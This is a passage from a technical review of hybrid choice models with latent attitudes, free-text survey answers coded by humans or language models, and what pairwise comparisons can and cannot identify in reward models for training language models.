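If the sequential estimate of 3.80 francs for the Swiss data were correct, a fairly weak correlation between the two errors, about 0.24, would explain why the joint estimate was 9.79 francs.

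Budziński and Czajkowski simulated the problem. In each of 1,000 artificial datasets, 1,000 people each made six choices between three options: the status quo and two alternatives with different quality and cost. An attitude affected how much weight people put on the status quo, quality and cost, and also determined two survey answers. The attitude was influenced by one observed characteristic and by a second variable, which also directly affected all three weights. They left this second variable out of most of the models they estimated.

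Their parameters imply a correlation of 0.58 between the attitude and the omitted variable, which makes it possible to predict the bias. One extra unit of the attitude truly lowers the weight on quality by 1, and one extra unit of the omitted variable raises it by 2. A person whose attitude is one unit higher has, on average, 0.58 more of the omitted variable, which adds 1.15 to her weight on quality. A model that attributes everything to the attitude should therefore find an effect of about $-1 + 1.15 = 0.15$, which has the wrong sign. The simulated estimates are close to this calculation:

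| Effect of the attitude on the weight for | True value | Predicted with the variable omitted | Hybrid model with random tastes | With correlated errors | With an extra latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | −2 | −3.15 | −3.17 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| Quality | −1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.01 |
| Cost (logarithm) | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Budziński and Czajkowski think the hybrid model with random tastes is probably the most common version in applied work. Without random tastes, the estimate for quality was worse, at 0.60.

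The hybrid model with random tastes still estimated average willingness to pay for quality well, at 10.8 compared with a true value of 10.3. A mixed logit without any attitude can estimate that average too. But researchers usually add attitudes to learn how those attitudes affect willingness to pay, and the hybrid model got that relation badly wrong.

### Correlated errors and extra latent variables

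Budziński and Czajkowski propose two remedies. One is to allow the error in the attitude to correlate with the random part of people's tastes, and to estimate that correlation. Suppose that the attitude is $z = \psi x + \omega$, where $x$ is an observed characteristic, and that the weight on quality is $\alpha + bz + r$. The random part $r$ may be related to $\omega$, so write it as $\rho\omega + s$, where $s$ is unrelated to $\omega$. The weight on quality is then

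$$\alpha + b\psi x + (b + \rho)\,\omega + s.$$

The answers to the attitude questions give $\psi$. The relation between the characteristic and the choices then gives $b$, and the remaining relation between the answers and the choices gives $\rho$. A standard hybrid model sets $\rho$ to zero, so its estimate of $b$ is a compromise between the values that would fit each of these two relations.

This works only if $x$ affects the choices solely through the attitude. Without such a characteristic, the data determine $b + \rho$ but not $b$ and $\rho$ separately, and Budziński and Czajkowski report that the estimates remain biased. For the Swiss travellers, the best candidate for $x$ might be having car-oriented parents. But such parents may also have taught their children to drive early, which would affect the children's travel directly.

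The other remedy is to add a second latent variable to represent whatever the researcher has left out. Suppose that the attitude is $z = z_0 + \kappa m$, where $m$ is the omitted variable and $z_0$ is the part of the attitude unrelated to it. If $m$ also has a direct effect $g$ on the weight for quality, then

$$bz + gm = bz_0 + (g + b\kappa)\,m, \qquad \lambda z = \lambda z_0 + \lambda\kappa\,m.$$

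A model with separate latent variables for $z_0$ and $m$, both of which affect tastes and answers, can therefore reproduce the data and recover $b$. In the simulation, the coefficient of the second latent variable for quality should be $2 - 0.58 = 1.42$, which matches the average estimate.

The extra latent variable is probably easier to add with existing software, but the results are harder to interpret. Both latent variables affect both answers, so the wording of the questions no longer shows which one is the attitude. In the simulation, the observed characteristic helps distinguish them because it affects only one. Without that characteristic, this remedy still gave estimates close to the true values, but the standard errors roughly doubled.

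The choice of remedy also depends on where the omitted variable enters the model. Some respondents tend to agree with every statement and may also tend to accept costly improvements. This tendency affects their answers but not the attitude itself, so allowing the attitude's error to correlate with tastes does not recover the true values. An extra latent variable suits this case better because it can affect the answers directly.

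These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated attitude strongly affected choices, its indicators were good, and the remedies matched how Budziński and Czajkowski had generated the data. Even so, the remedies needed about 700 people to give accurate estimates, while 500 were enough for the model with no omitted variable. As of 2022, Budziński and Czajkowski knew of no applied study that had used either remedy.

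### Weak links between attitudes, answers and choices

Campbell and Sandorf (2020), in *The use of latent variable models in policy*, examined what happens when an attitude has little effect on choices or when the survey measures it badly. In each simulated dataset, 500 people chose six times between two environmental options, which differed in the area protected, the share of broadleaved trees, recreation and cost. A single question with three possible answers measured their environmental attitude. The simulations used five strengths for the link between the attitude and tastes, and five for the link between the attitude and the answer, which gave 25 settings. They generated 100 datasets for each setting and fitted six models to each dataset. No variable affected both the attitude and the choices, so endogeneity was not an issue.

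The estimates were biased even for the model that had generated the data, including when the search started from the true values. In general, the estimated standard deviation of the attitude was too low and, where the attitude affected the answer, the estimated loading was too high. When Campbell and Sandorf also allowed people's tastes to correlate freely, the loading became negative, as if people with stronger environmental attitudes reported weaker ones. They conclude that hybrid models are hard to estimate even under "perfect" conditions.

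A missing normalization may be a simpler explanation. They describe estimating the attitude's standard deviation, its loading and all its effects on tastes, and they mention no restriction on any of these. If they left the attitude's unit free, the estimates could drift away from the true values without worsening the fit. They acknowledge another possible cause, that 500 random draws per estimate may have been too few. Budziński and Czajkowski fixed the unit and recovered the true values, though they also had a second indicator and an observed characteristic to help.

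Campbell and Sandorf's results on willingness to pay are more informative, because they don't depend on the attitude's unit. When willingness to pay was almost unrelated to the attitude, all six models recovered its distribution about equally well. For the protected area, models that used the survey answer did better than the others once the correlation between the attitude and willingness to pay passed about 0.2. When the correlation was weak or moderate, putting the answer directly into the utility formula worked better than the hybrid model, despite the measurement error. The hybrid model did better only when the correlation was strong.

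The answer also helped describe particular groups. Models without it overestimated willingness to pay among people with anti-environmental leanings and underestimated it among people with pro-environmental leanings, and these errors grew as the attitude became more important.

### The multiple indicator solution

Researchers sometimes include an attitude or perception only because omitting it would bias other estimates. If faster trains are also more comfortable, a model that omits comfort will attribute some of comfort's appeal to speed and overestimate what people would pay to save time. A hybrid model could treat comfort as a latent variable, but Fernández Antolín, Guevara-Cue and Bierlaire (2015), in *Correcting for endogeneity using the EMIS method*, warn that this may not fully remove the bias. If comfort depends on attributes of the train that the structural equation omits, the equation's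 error may still be correlated with travel time.

They describe an alternative, the multiple indicator solution, which needs two indicators of the omitted variable but no structural equation. Let $t$ be travel time and $c$ comfort, and leave out the other attributes:

$$U = \alpha + \beta_t t + \beta_c c + \varepsilon, \qquad I_1 = a_0 + a_1 c + e_1, \qquad I_2 = d_0 + d_1 c + e_2.$$

Solving the equation for $I_1$ for comfort and substituting the result into the utility gives

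$$U = (\alpha - \theta a_0) + \beta_t t + \theta I_1 + (\varepsilon - \theta e_1), \qquad \theta = \frac{\beta_c}{a_1}.$$

Comfort no longer appears in the utility equation, but $I_1$ contains the error $e_1$, which is now also part of the error in utility. The researcher therefore runs a linear regression of $I_1$ on $I_2$ and the observed attributes, and keeps the residual. Since $I_2$ is related to comfort but not to $e_1$, the residual captures $e_1$. She then estimates a choice model with travel time, $I_1$ and the residual. Including the residual accounts for the part of the utility error that is correlated with $I_1$, and so removes the bias from the other coefficients, up to a common change of scale.

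An example without travel time shows why the second indicator helps. Comfort has a variance of 1 and an effect of 2 on utility, and both indicators have loadings of 1 and error variances of 1. If utility were observable, regressing it on $I_1$ alone would give an effect of $2/2 = 1$, because half the variance of $I_1$ is noise. Dividing the covariance of utility with $I_2$ by the covariance of $I_1$ with $I_2$ gives $2/1 = 2$, the true effect. In a linear model, adding the residual from a regression of $I_1$ on $I_2$ to the utility regression gives the same answer.

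The method assumes that both indicators reflect the omitted variable and that neither depends directly on the observed attributes. Their errors must be unrelated to each other and to the error in utility. If a bad mood lowers both ratings of the train, $I_2$ is related to $e_1$ and the correction fails. The method also assumes that, once comfort is in the model, nothing else that affects utility is correlated with comfort.

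Chorus and Kroesen's argument gives reasons to doubt that last assumption for attitudes and perceptions. If comfort has a covariance of 0.5 with the error in utility, perhaps because regular passengers come to think of their train as comfortable, the estimate in the example rises from 2 to 2.5. More questions about comfort wouldn't help, because each answer would also be correlated with the error. Budziński and Czajkowski doubt for this reason that the method would work in their simulation. They suggest instead using a proxy that affects tastes only through the attitude, such as their observed characteristic, but warn that real surveys may not contain one.

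## Free-text answers as measurements of attitudes

Rating scales only let people respond to statements a researcher wrote. An open question, such as "Do you think buses are useful, and why?", lets them choose what to talk about, as annotators do when they write critiques. According to *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021), apparently nobody had yet used full natural language processing to bring written text into a choice model, and the nearest attempt used adjectives.

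### Adjectives as indicators

Glerum, Atasoy and Bierlaire (2014), in *Using semi-open questions to integrate perceptions in choice models*, analysed a semi-open question in the CarPostal survey that asked for three adjectives describing each of six ways to travel. Social scientists sorted the adjectives from 1,763 people into themes, including comfort. Then 25 students and employees of EPFL scored each of the 22 comfort words from −2 for discomfort to 2 for comfort. The scores served as indicators of a latent variable, the perceived comfort of public transport, in ordinary measurement equations. Each person could supply up to nine scores, three each for the train, the post bus and other local transport.

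The raters mostly agreed about "comfortable", which averaged 1.72. But "hardly full" averaged −0.28, with a standard deviation of 1.28, even though a nearly empty bus is presumably comfortable. One rater gave "uncomfortable" a 2 and "suffocating" a 1, perhaps scoring how relevant each word was to comfort and ignoring whether it meant more or less of it.

Glerum and colleagues estimated the model separately with each of the 25 raters' scores, and comfort had a significant effect on choices in 24 of the estimates. The effect was negative for several raters, but average comfort and the effects of age and employment had also changed sign, so these estimates describe the same model with the latent variable reversed.

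The choice of rater hardly affected the overall forecasts. The predicted share of public transport was 27.8%, with a standard deviation across raters of 0.1 percentage points, and the value of an hour on public transport was 12.3 francs, plus or minus 0.3. The stable share is only weak evidence that the coding was sound, because a logit with a constant for each option comes close to the observed shares whatever else it contains.

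The fit to the choices is also a poor test of the coding. With the scores of the rater who rated "uncomfortable" favourably, the choice model had a log-likelihood of −1,199, compared with −1,192 for the most typical rater. A plain logit with the same characteristics and no adjectives reached −1,153. All these models predict choices from travellers' characteristics and trips, without using the travellers' own words, so even absurd scores worsen the fit only slightly. A prediction that used each traveller's adjectives would be a harder test.

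Coding also creates a problem that rating scales don't have. A rater who misreads "packed" misreads it for the train, the bus and every traveller, so the errors in the nine indicators are correlated. Averaging over more raters might reduce this error, but collecting more adjectives won't. In a follow-up, Glerum and Bierlaire modelled the raters' response styles and put the estimated scores into a hybrid choice model.

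### Topics as indicators

*Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira, 2022) compared rating-scale answers with free-text answers. Its 3,002 American respondents made hypothetical choices between commuting in a regular car, a private self-driving car and a shared one. Each person received one of three questionnaires at random. The first measured how useful and how easy to use people thought self-driving cars would be, using nine statements with five-point scales. The second asked two open questions before the same scales. The third had only open questions, such as "Do you believe that Autonomous Vehicles are useful? Explain why."

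To turn sentences into variables, Baburajan and colleagues corrected the spelling, joined negations into single terms ("don't trust" became "no_trust"), reduced words to their stems and removed common words. This shortened the average answer about usefulness from 22 words to 8. They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and describes each answer as a mixture of them. It found four topics in the answers about ease of use and seven in those about usefulness. Some topics covered subjects that the scales had left out, including congestion, the environment and mobility for disabled people.

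A topic share is an awkward measure of an attitude, because the shares in an answer must add up to one. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally keen on self-driving cars, and both believe that the cars would be safer, save time and help disabled people. Ana writes one sentence, about safety, while Ben writes a sentence about each benefit. Safety then makes up almost all of Ana's answer but about a third of Ben's, although they hold the same opinion of it. Cleo agrees with both of them but writes only "Yes, I think they are useful". Her answer isn't in the data, because Baburajan and colleagues dropped answers of fewer than seven words.

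A topic may also capture what an answer is about but not the opinion it expresses. One of the ease-of-use topics has "drive", "control", "driver", "make" and "easier" as its top words. Someone who expects the car to make driving easier could score highly on it, and so could someone who worries that the driver will lose control.

### One attitude behind both kinds of question

Baburajan and colleagues also fitted a combined model to all three groups. It assumes that a person has the same kind of latent attitude whichever questionnaire she received:

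$$z_n = \alpha_v + \gamma_v x_n + \omega_n.$$

Here $v$ is the questionnaire, $x_n$ contains her ratings or topic shares, and $\omega_n$ is a standard normal error. In their application, $z_n$ is a pair of numbers. The constants and coefficients differ between questionnaires, but the attitude has the same effect on choices in all three. Nobody answered more than one questionnaire, so only the shared choice equation connects ratings to topics.

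This equation makes the attitude depend on the answers, the reverse of a measurement equation. Substituting it into the utility gives $\beta\gamma_v x_n + \beta\omega_n$, so the answers enter the utility directly, along with random noise. The model therefore doesn't correct for errors in the answers, even though making that correction was a main reason for using latent variables.

The direction matters even more when Baburajan and colleagues use the model to predict, from people's open answers, the ratings they would have given. Of the people who rated the statement "I will find autonomous vehicles easy to use", 15% disagreed. Among those who got only open questions, the model predicts that 48% would have disagreed, even though people were assigned to the two groups at random. Many combinations of nine ratings produce the same pair of attitude numbers, and the model lacks a measurement equation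 to specify which combinations people actually give.

To compare the questionnaires, Baburajan and colleagues estimated the models on 80% of the data and predicted the rest:

| Questionnaire | Chose the regular car | Correct predictions, separate models | Correct predictions, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 49.9% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| Ratings after open questions | 40.8% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
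| Open questions only | 39.2% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

They conclude that open answers predict less well than ratings, and suggest that the cleaning may have removed useful information. But always guessing the regular car would have been right about 50%, 41% and 39% of the time in the three groups, and the separate models beat that guess by roughly 5, 15 and 7 percentage points. By this standard, the topics did no worse than ratings alone, and ratings after open questions did clearly best. The combined model was about as accurate as the separate ones.

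More surprisingly, the first column shows that people who had to write something were about ten percentage points less likely to choose the regular car. Writing about self-driving cars may have made them take the new options more seriously, in which case the questions changed the choices they were supposed to explain. Filtering may also have contributed, because people could be excluded for writing too little only if their questionnaire had open questions. In the group with only open questions, 24% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% in the group with only ratings.

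### Silence and indifference

Among people who received only the scales, 49% agreed with the statement, one of nine, that self-driving cars are useful to someone who is drowsy, drunk or on drugs. But no topic about this emerged from the open answers. Many people evidently hold this opinion without thinking to mention it. Similarly, an annotator may care about tone but write a critique that discusses only accuracy.

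In the Swiss survey, only 16% of the spaces for adjectives about public transport contained a comfort word, and about 10% of the people who answered never used one. If two travellers find the bus equally uncomfortable, one could write "packed, late, infrequent" and the other "slow, late, infrequent". The typical rater gives "packed" a −2, so the first traveller gets a strongly negative comfort score and the second gets no comfort score.

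Glerum and colleagues left missing scores out of the likelihood. This is harmless only if whether people mention comfort is unrelated to how comfortable they find public transport, given everything else in the data. But complaints are probably easier to think of than praise. Suppose that half of travellers find the bus uncomfortable and 60% of them say so, while only 20% of the others mention comfort. Then 75% of the people who mention comfort are complaining, and a researcher who ignores everyone else will overestimate how many travellers find the bus uncomfortable. Treating silence as a neutral score would also be wrong, since a third of the silent travellers are uncomfortable and two thirds are not.

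A better model would include the probability $m(z)$ that someone with perception $z$ mentions comfort at all. The contribution to the likelihood, for a given $z$, is then

$$m(z)\,g(I \mid z) \ \text{ if she mentions it,} \qquad 1 - m(z) \ \text{ if she does not.}$$

The words alone can't identify this model. In the example, 30% of travellers complain about comfort, 10% praise it and 60% don't mention it. The same figures would result if only 30% found the bus uncomfortable, all of them said so, and one in seven of the others praised its comfort. Comfort ratings from all travellers, or from a random subset, could distinguish the two cases.

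Hobbs and Green (2025), in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes*, argue that similar people mention different things because they start from a broad attitude that is hard to put into words and then choose a narrower statement to stand in for it. Three people who strongly disapprove of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform law of 2010, might write about "free enterprise", the "individual mandate" and "socialism". A coder who puts these answers in three categories has read each one correctly but missed the strong disapproval they share.

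If this is right, people should often change their specific reasons while keeping their general attitude. Hobbs and Green checked this with 1,094 people who explained their opinion of the law in both 2016 and 2018. Common words, and broad dimensions that Hobbs and Green built from the words that accompany them, were more consistent over time than rare words and less common topics. But a consistent dimension doesn't necessarily measure an attitude. They warn that the main difference between answers can be communication style, which may be just as stable as an opinion.

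### Language models as coders

Language models have made coding open-ended survey answers much cheaper, and probably better. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) still described the quality of their coding as poorly understood. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, found that the most advanced models applied a researcher's coding scheme better than student assistants did, and that training data improved them further. Soria (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding*, recommends defining each category in detail and assigning a category only when several models agree. Requiring agreement should reduce false mentions but probably also misses more real ones.

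Some coding error is tolerable. Of the travellers above, 60% mention comfort if they find the bus uncomfortable and 20% if they don't. A coder who catches 80% of real mentions, and wrongly records one in 10% of the other answers, will report 52% and 24%. The gap falls from 40 to 28 percentage points, which a hybrid choice model can account for with a weaker loading. A weaker loading isn't enough if the coder misses more mentions by people who write briefly or badly, and those people also travel differently, because differences in fluency would then look like differences in attitude.

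In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used a language model to identify the reasons people gave for their choices. Each of 86 people made 20 choices between lotteries and explained each one afterwards, typically in 27 words. The model checked each explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the option with the better worst outcome, and typically found seven. In 95% of cases, the person had chosen the option that most of these reasons favoured. The paper also reports a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between the length of the explanations and how often the model identified reasons, so length may affect the model's coding here too.

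The 95% figure shows that the model could tell from an explanation which lottery the person had taken. But an explanation written after a choice usually reveals the choice, so the reasons might not predict anything else. Fuławka and colleagues therefore also used the reasons to predict choices whose explanations they had held back. The reasons people in general gave for the same pair of lotteries predicted 76.3% of these choices correctly, slightly better than prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, which predicted 73.1% or 74.8% depending on the version. But a person's own reasons for her other choices predicted only 65.1%, the same as the average reasons of the whole sample.

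In this experiment, then, the stated reasons carried a good deal of information about the lotteries but almost none about lasting differences between people, which a latent attitude is meant to capture. Recording what people say while they decide may capture more. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* reports that, across 44,038 risky choices, transcripts of people thinking aloud predicted behaviour better than classic cognitive models did. But someone thinking aloud may announce her decision before she presses the button, so predicting that choice accurately from the transcript is again weaker evidence than predicting her next one.

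## What comparisons alone leave undetermined in a reward model

Critiques can help a developer who has too few comparisons, but they could be more useful for questions that even unlimited comparisons would not answer.

### Zeros, units and error distributions

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and the logit formula uses only the difference between their scores. A developer could therefore add 5 to the score of every response to the tenant with the broken boiler, and 300 to every response to someone who wants a poem, without changing the predicted probability of any choice. The trained network may still score a letter for the tenant higher than a poem, but that difference comes from the network's design and training, since no annotator compared the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point more generally: scores are comparable only between items connected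 by similar training comparisons.

The unit is also open. If the noise in annotators' judgments has scale $s$, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/s}}.$$

The standard reward model sets the noise scale $s$ to 1 for every prompt. If the noise is the same everywhere, this only fixes the unit of reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise differ between prompts, which is more realistic, since annotators presumably make more mistakes about a physics derivation than about a limerick. But with this change, multiplying the rewards and the noise for one prompt by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. If 73% of annotators prefer the better derivation, the reward gap could be 1 with a noise scale of 1, or 5 with a noise scale of 5.

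The shape of the error distribution is also an assumption, but comparisons can test it. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The reward gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so the logit predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, while normal errors predict 89%. It would take thousands of judgments to tell these apart. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that sufficiently rich comparisons among three or more responses determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one common unit, even if the error distribution is unknown. This result assumes that the errors have the same distribution for every prompt, so it doesn't solve the problem of noise that differs between prompts.

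### Which ambiguities affect training

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit even unlimited data. A developer doesn't need to know which version is correct if they all lead to the same result for the developer's purpose.

The constant for each prompt is harmless in this sense. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

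$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight on the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies all the terms on the right by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1.

Skalse and colleagues study a similar ambiguity about which step earns the reward in tasks with several steps. If a model writes a response word by word, moving credit from the last word to the first leaves the total unchanged, so comparisons of whole responses can't show which words made one better. The model that earns the most reward is the same either way, although a critique that points to those words might make it easier to learn.

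Not knowing the unit of reward does little harm if all rewards share it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight $\eta$. Kallus notes that even this effect disappears if the developer fixes how far the model may move instead of fixing $\eta$.

A unit that differs between prompts does matter, because training trades off improvements on one prompt against improvements on another. Take two equally common prompts. On one, the worse response contains a spelling mistake, and on the other it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Annotators prefer the better response 95% of the time in both cases, so the logit gives a reward gap of 2.9 for both. If the starting model gives the better response half the time, training might raise both to 73%. Now suppose the dose matters 20 times as much as the spelling. With the same total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting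 model, the best model would give the safe dose 82% of the time and the correct spelling 52% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar pair of examples and prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's most preferred model from comparisons alone. The problem would disappear if training could produce the best response to every prompt, but the penalty and the model's limited capacity force trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. Some of those increases could be reasonable, such as where the annotator made a mistake.

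Noise in the judgments can make them more informative. Annotators who never made mistakes would choose the better response every time, whether it was slightly or far better. Skalse and colleagues show that errors that follow a logit model reveal the size of the gap, provided the data show how often people choose each response in a pair. They stress that this depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. Knowing only how the outcomes rank isn't enough when it is uncertain which will occur. To choose between a decent answer and one that is equally likely to be brilliant or harmful, a developer has to know how much better the brilliant answer is than the decent one, and how much worse the harmful one is.

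Comparisons also don't determine the reward for outcomes that couldn't occur in the environment where the developer collected the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues warn that a learned reward is not guaranteed to give good results in an environment with very different possible states. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a response unlike any that annotators saw. Kallus avoids this problem by assuming that the comparisons cover the responses the starting model gives. The limit on how far training can move the model then helps keep its responses within that range.

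### Four explanations for a 60–40 split

The share of annotators who choose each response doesn't show whether they all have the same rewards. Suppose that 60% choose response A and 40% choose B. The standard reward model gives A an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. This is correct if everyone has that utility gap and choices vary only because of logit noise, so that anyone asked again would choose A with probability 0.6. But the data would be exactly the same if 60% firmly preferred A and 40% firmly preferred B, provided that each person judges once and the developer doesn't know who made which judgment.

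A third possibility is that 20% firmly prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 80% don't care and choose at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out the full range of explanations for a split like this. If $m$ is a person's probability of choosing A minus her probability of choosing B, the variance of $m$ across people measures lasting disagreement. For a 60–40 split, this variance can be anything from 0 to 0.96, and the share of judgments with no real preference behind them can be anything from 0 to 80%. The two upper limits can't both hold, because the variance reaches 0.96 only when everyone has a firm preference.

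Asking the same person twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the probability that two people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Applied to the three populations above, and to a fourth that behaves like the car lovers and their neighbours, this gives:

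| Population | Choose A | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0.405 | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A, 80% don't care | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 60% | 48% | 40% | 0% |

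Repeating the question separates the first two populations from each other and from the rest, but the last two still look alike unless people are allowed to abstain.

The right response to a split depends on its cause. If everyone has the same small preference, the developer needs more judgments to measure it. If people firmly disagree, more judgments won't resolve the disagreement, and she could consider giving different users different answers. If most people don't care, she can choose A without making anyone worse off. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a similar choice among treating disagreement as noise, personalizing, and asking for more information. A rule based only on anonymous comparisons did about as well as chance, while a rule that also used repeated judgments and abstentions reliably chose correctly.

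*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) interprets the standard model more modestly. The data contain the probability that one response beats another, whatever produced it, and fitting the usual formula finds the closest approximation to those probabilities. On this reading, 0.405 correctly summarizes the vote in all four populations, but it is misleading when a developer treats it as the strength of anyone's preference.

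### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, her instructions, or a passing error. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students about college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

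Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$. But 80% of annotators prefer the response without it, so the reward model scores that response 1.39 higher. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. Taking an average also assumes that one student's unit is worth as much as another's, which the students' choices don't show either.

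A single reward model instead ranks responses by what they call the Borda count, after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 46 |
| B, C, A | 45 |
| A, C, B | 5 |
| B, A, C | 4 |

Response A beats response B in 51% of comparisons and response C in 55%, but B beats C in 95%. If annotators compare every pair equally often, B wins 72% of its comparisons and A wins only 53%, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Without C, it would give A the highest score. The fitted order of A and B therefore depends partly on which other responses the developer collected.

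Annotators could also exploit this rule. If the 46 who rank A first pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, and the comparisons wouldn't show whether anyone had acted on it. DPO also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

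Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A distributional model that judged each response by the low end of its range preferred the harmful response for 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary judgments of helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

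The distributional models also attributed a larger share of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the mixed data than on either half alone. In one version, the share was 47% for the mixed data, 11% for the helpfulness data and 23% for the harmlessness data. The method can therefore detect hidden context, but it can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise or indifference, because all four populations in the 60–40 example would produce the same comparisons.

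### Two responses or three

Econometricians have studied when choices reveal how tastes vary across a population. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) apply this work to language models. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, with weights that differ between people.

The proof that pairwise comparisons are not enough uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half. Suppose responses can be short, medium or long, and half the annotators gain 3 units of utility from each step up in length while the other half lose 3. A response one step longer than its alternative wins with probability 0.953 among the first half and 0.047 among the second, which averages to 50%. A long response beats a short one with probabilities 0.998 and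 0.002, which also averages to 50%. A population that doesn't care about length would also split 50/50 on every pair.

If each person instead chooses one of the three responses, a population that doesn't care about length gives each response a third of the choices. In the divided population, the short and long responses get about 47.6% each and the medium one gets 4.7%. Pairwise comparisons couldn't show that the medium response is almost nobody's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem that one choice per person among at least three options identifies the whole distribution of tastes, provided that the features vary enough and people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see.

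They also ran a simulation with two opposite personality types and a third type, in which each simulated user made one choice. Their method sorted users into types and trained a language model for each. When users chose between two responses, the best of these models correctly predicted the choices of the two opposite types 52% and 55% of the time. When users chose among three, accuracy was 58% for both types. The improvement is small compared with the 76% and 77% reached by training with known types. Part of it may come simply from the fact that a choice among three responses carries more information than a choice between two.

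Comparisons alone can sometimes recover the whole distribution of tastes, so the paper's subtitle, which refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", is too strong. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that choices between two options reveal how much more common each set of tastes is than its exact opposite. If everyone likes accuracy, no two people can have exactly opposite tastes, so this difference is enough to recover the whole distribution. The result requires features that vary without limit, but a simple example shows the idea. Suppose everyone gains 2 units from a step up in accuracy, and one response in a pair is one step longer and one step more accurate than the other. It wins 88% of the time if nobody cares about length, but only 63% of the time if people are divided over length as before. Pairs of equal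 length would confirm the weight on accuracy.

A developer could also keep using pairwise comparisons but record who made each one. Suppose each annotator compares a medium response with a long one for two different prompts. If nobody cares about length, 25% will choose the long response both times, compared with 45% in the divided population. Chidambaram and colleagues object that learning one person's full set of weights takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are weights, which is impractical for a large network. But finding out only whether people disagree about length takes far fewer comparisons per person.

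### Data that could separate the cases

Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Adding anonymous comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce ambiguity in this way, but several other kinds of data could.

Asking a person to make the same comparison again is the most direct way to separate noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues assume that her two answers are independent given her tastes, much as hybrid choice models assume that choices and answers to attitude questions are independent given a person's attitudes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, noise will look like a firm preference.

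The number of judgments required is another obstacle. With the values used in their simulation, the general guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of judgments and 36,000 single ones to reach 95% confidence for one pair of responses. The guarantee is very cautious, since the simulation used 512 single judgments and at most 64 repeats. Even these numbers far exceed the three to five judgments per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, so a developer would have to pool information across prompts.

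Knowing who made each judgment makes such pooling easier. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators averaged roughly 20 or more judgments each. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve training, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single model for all of them.

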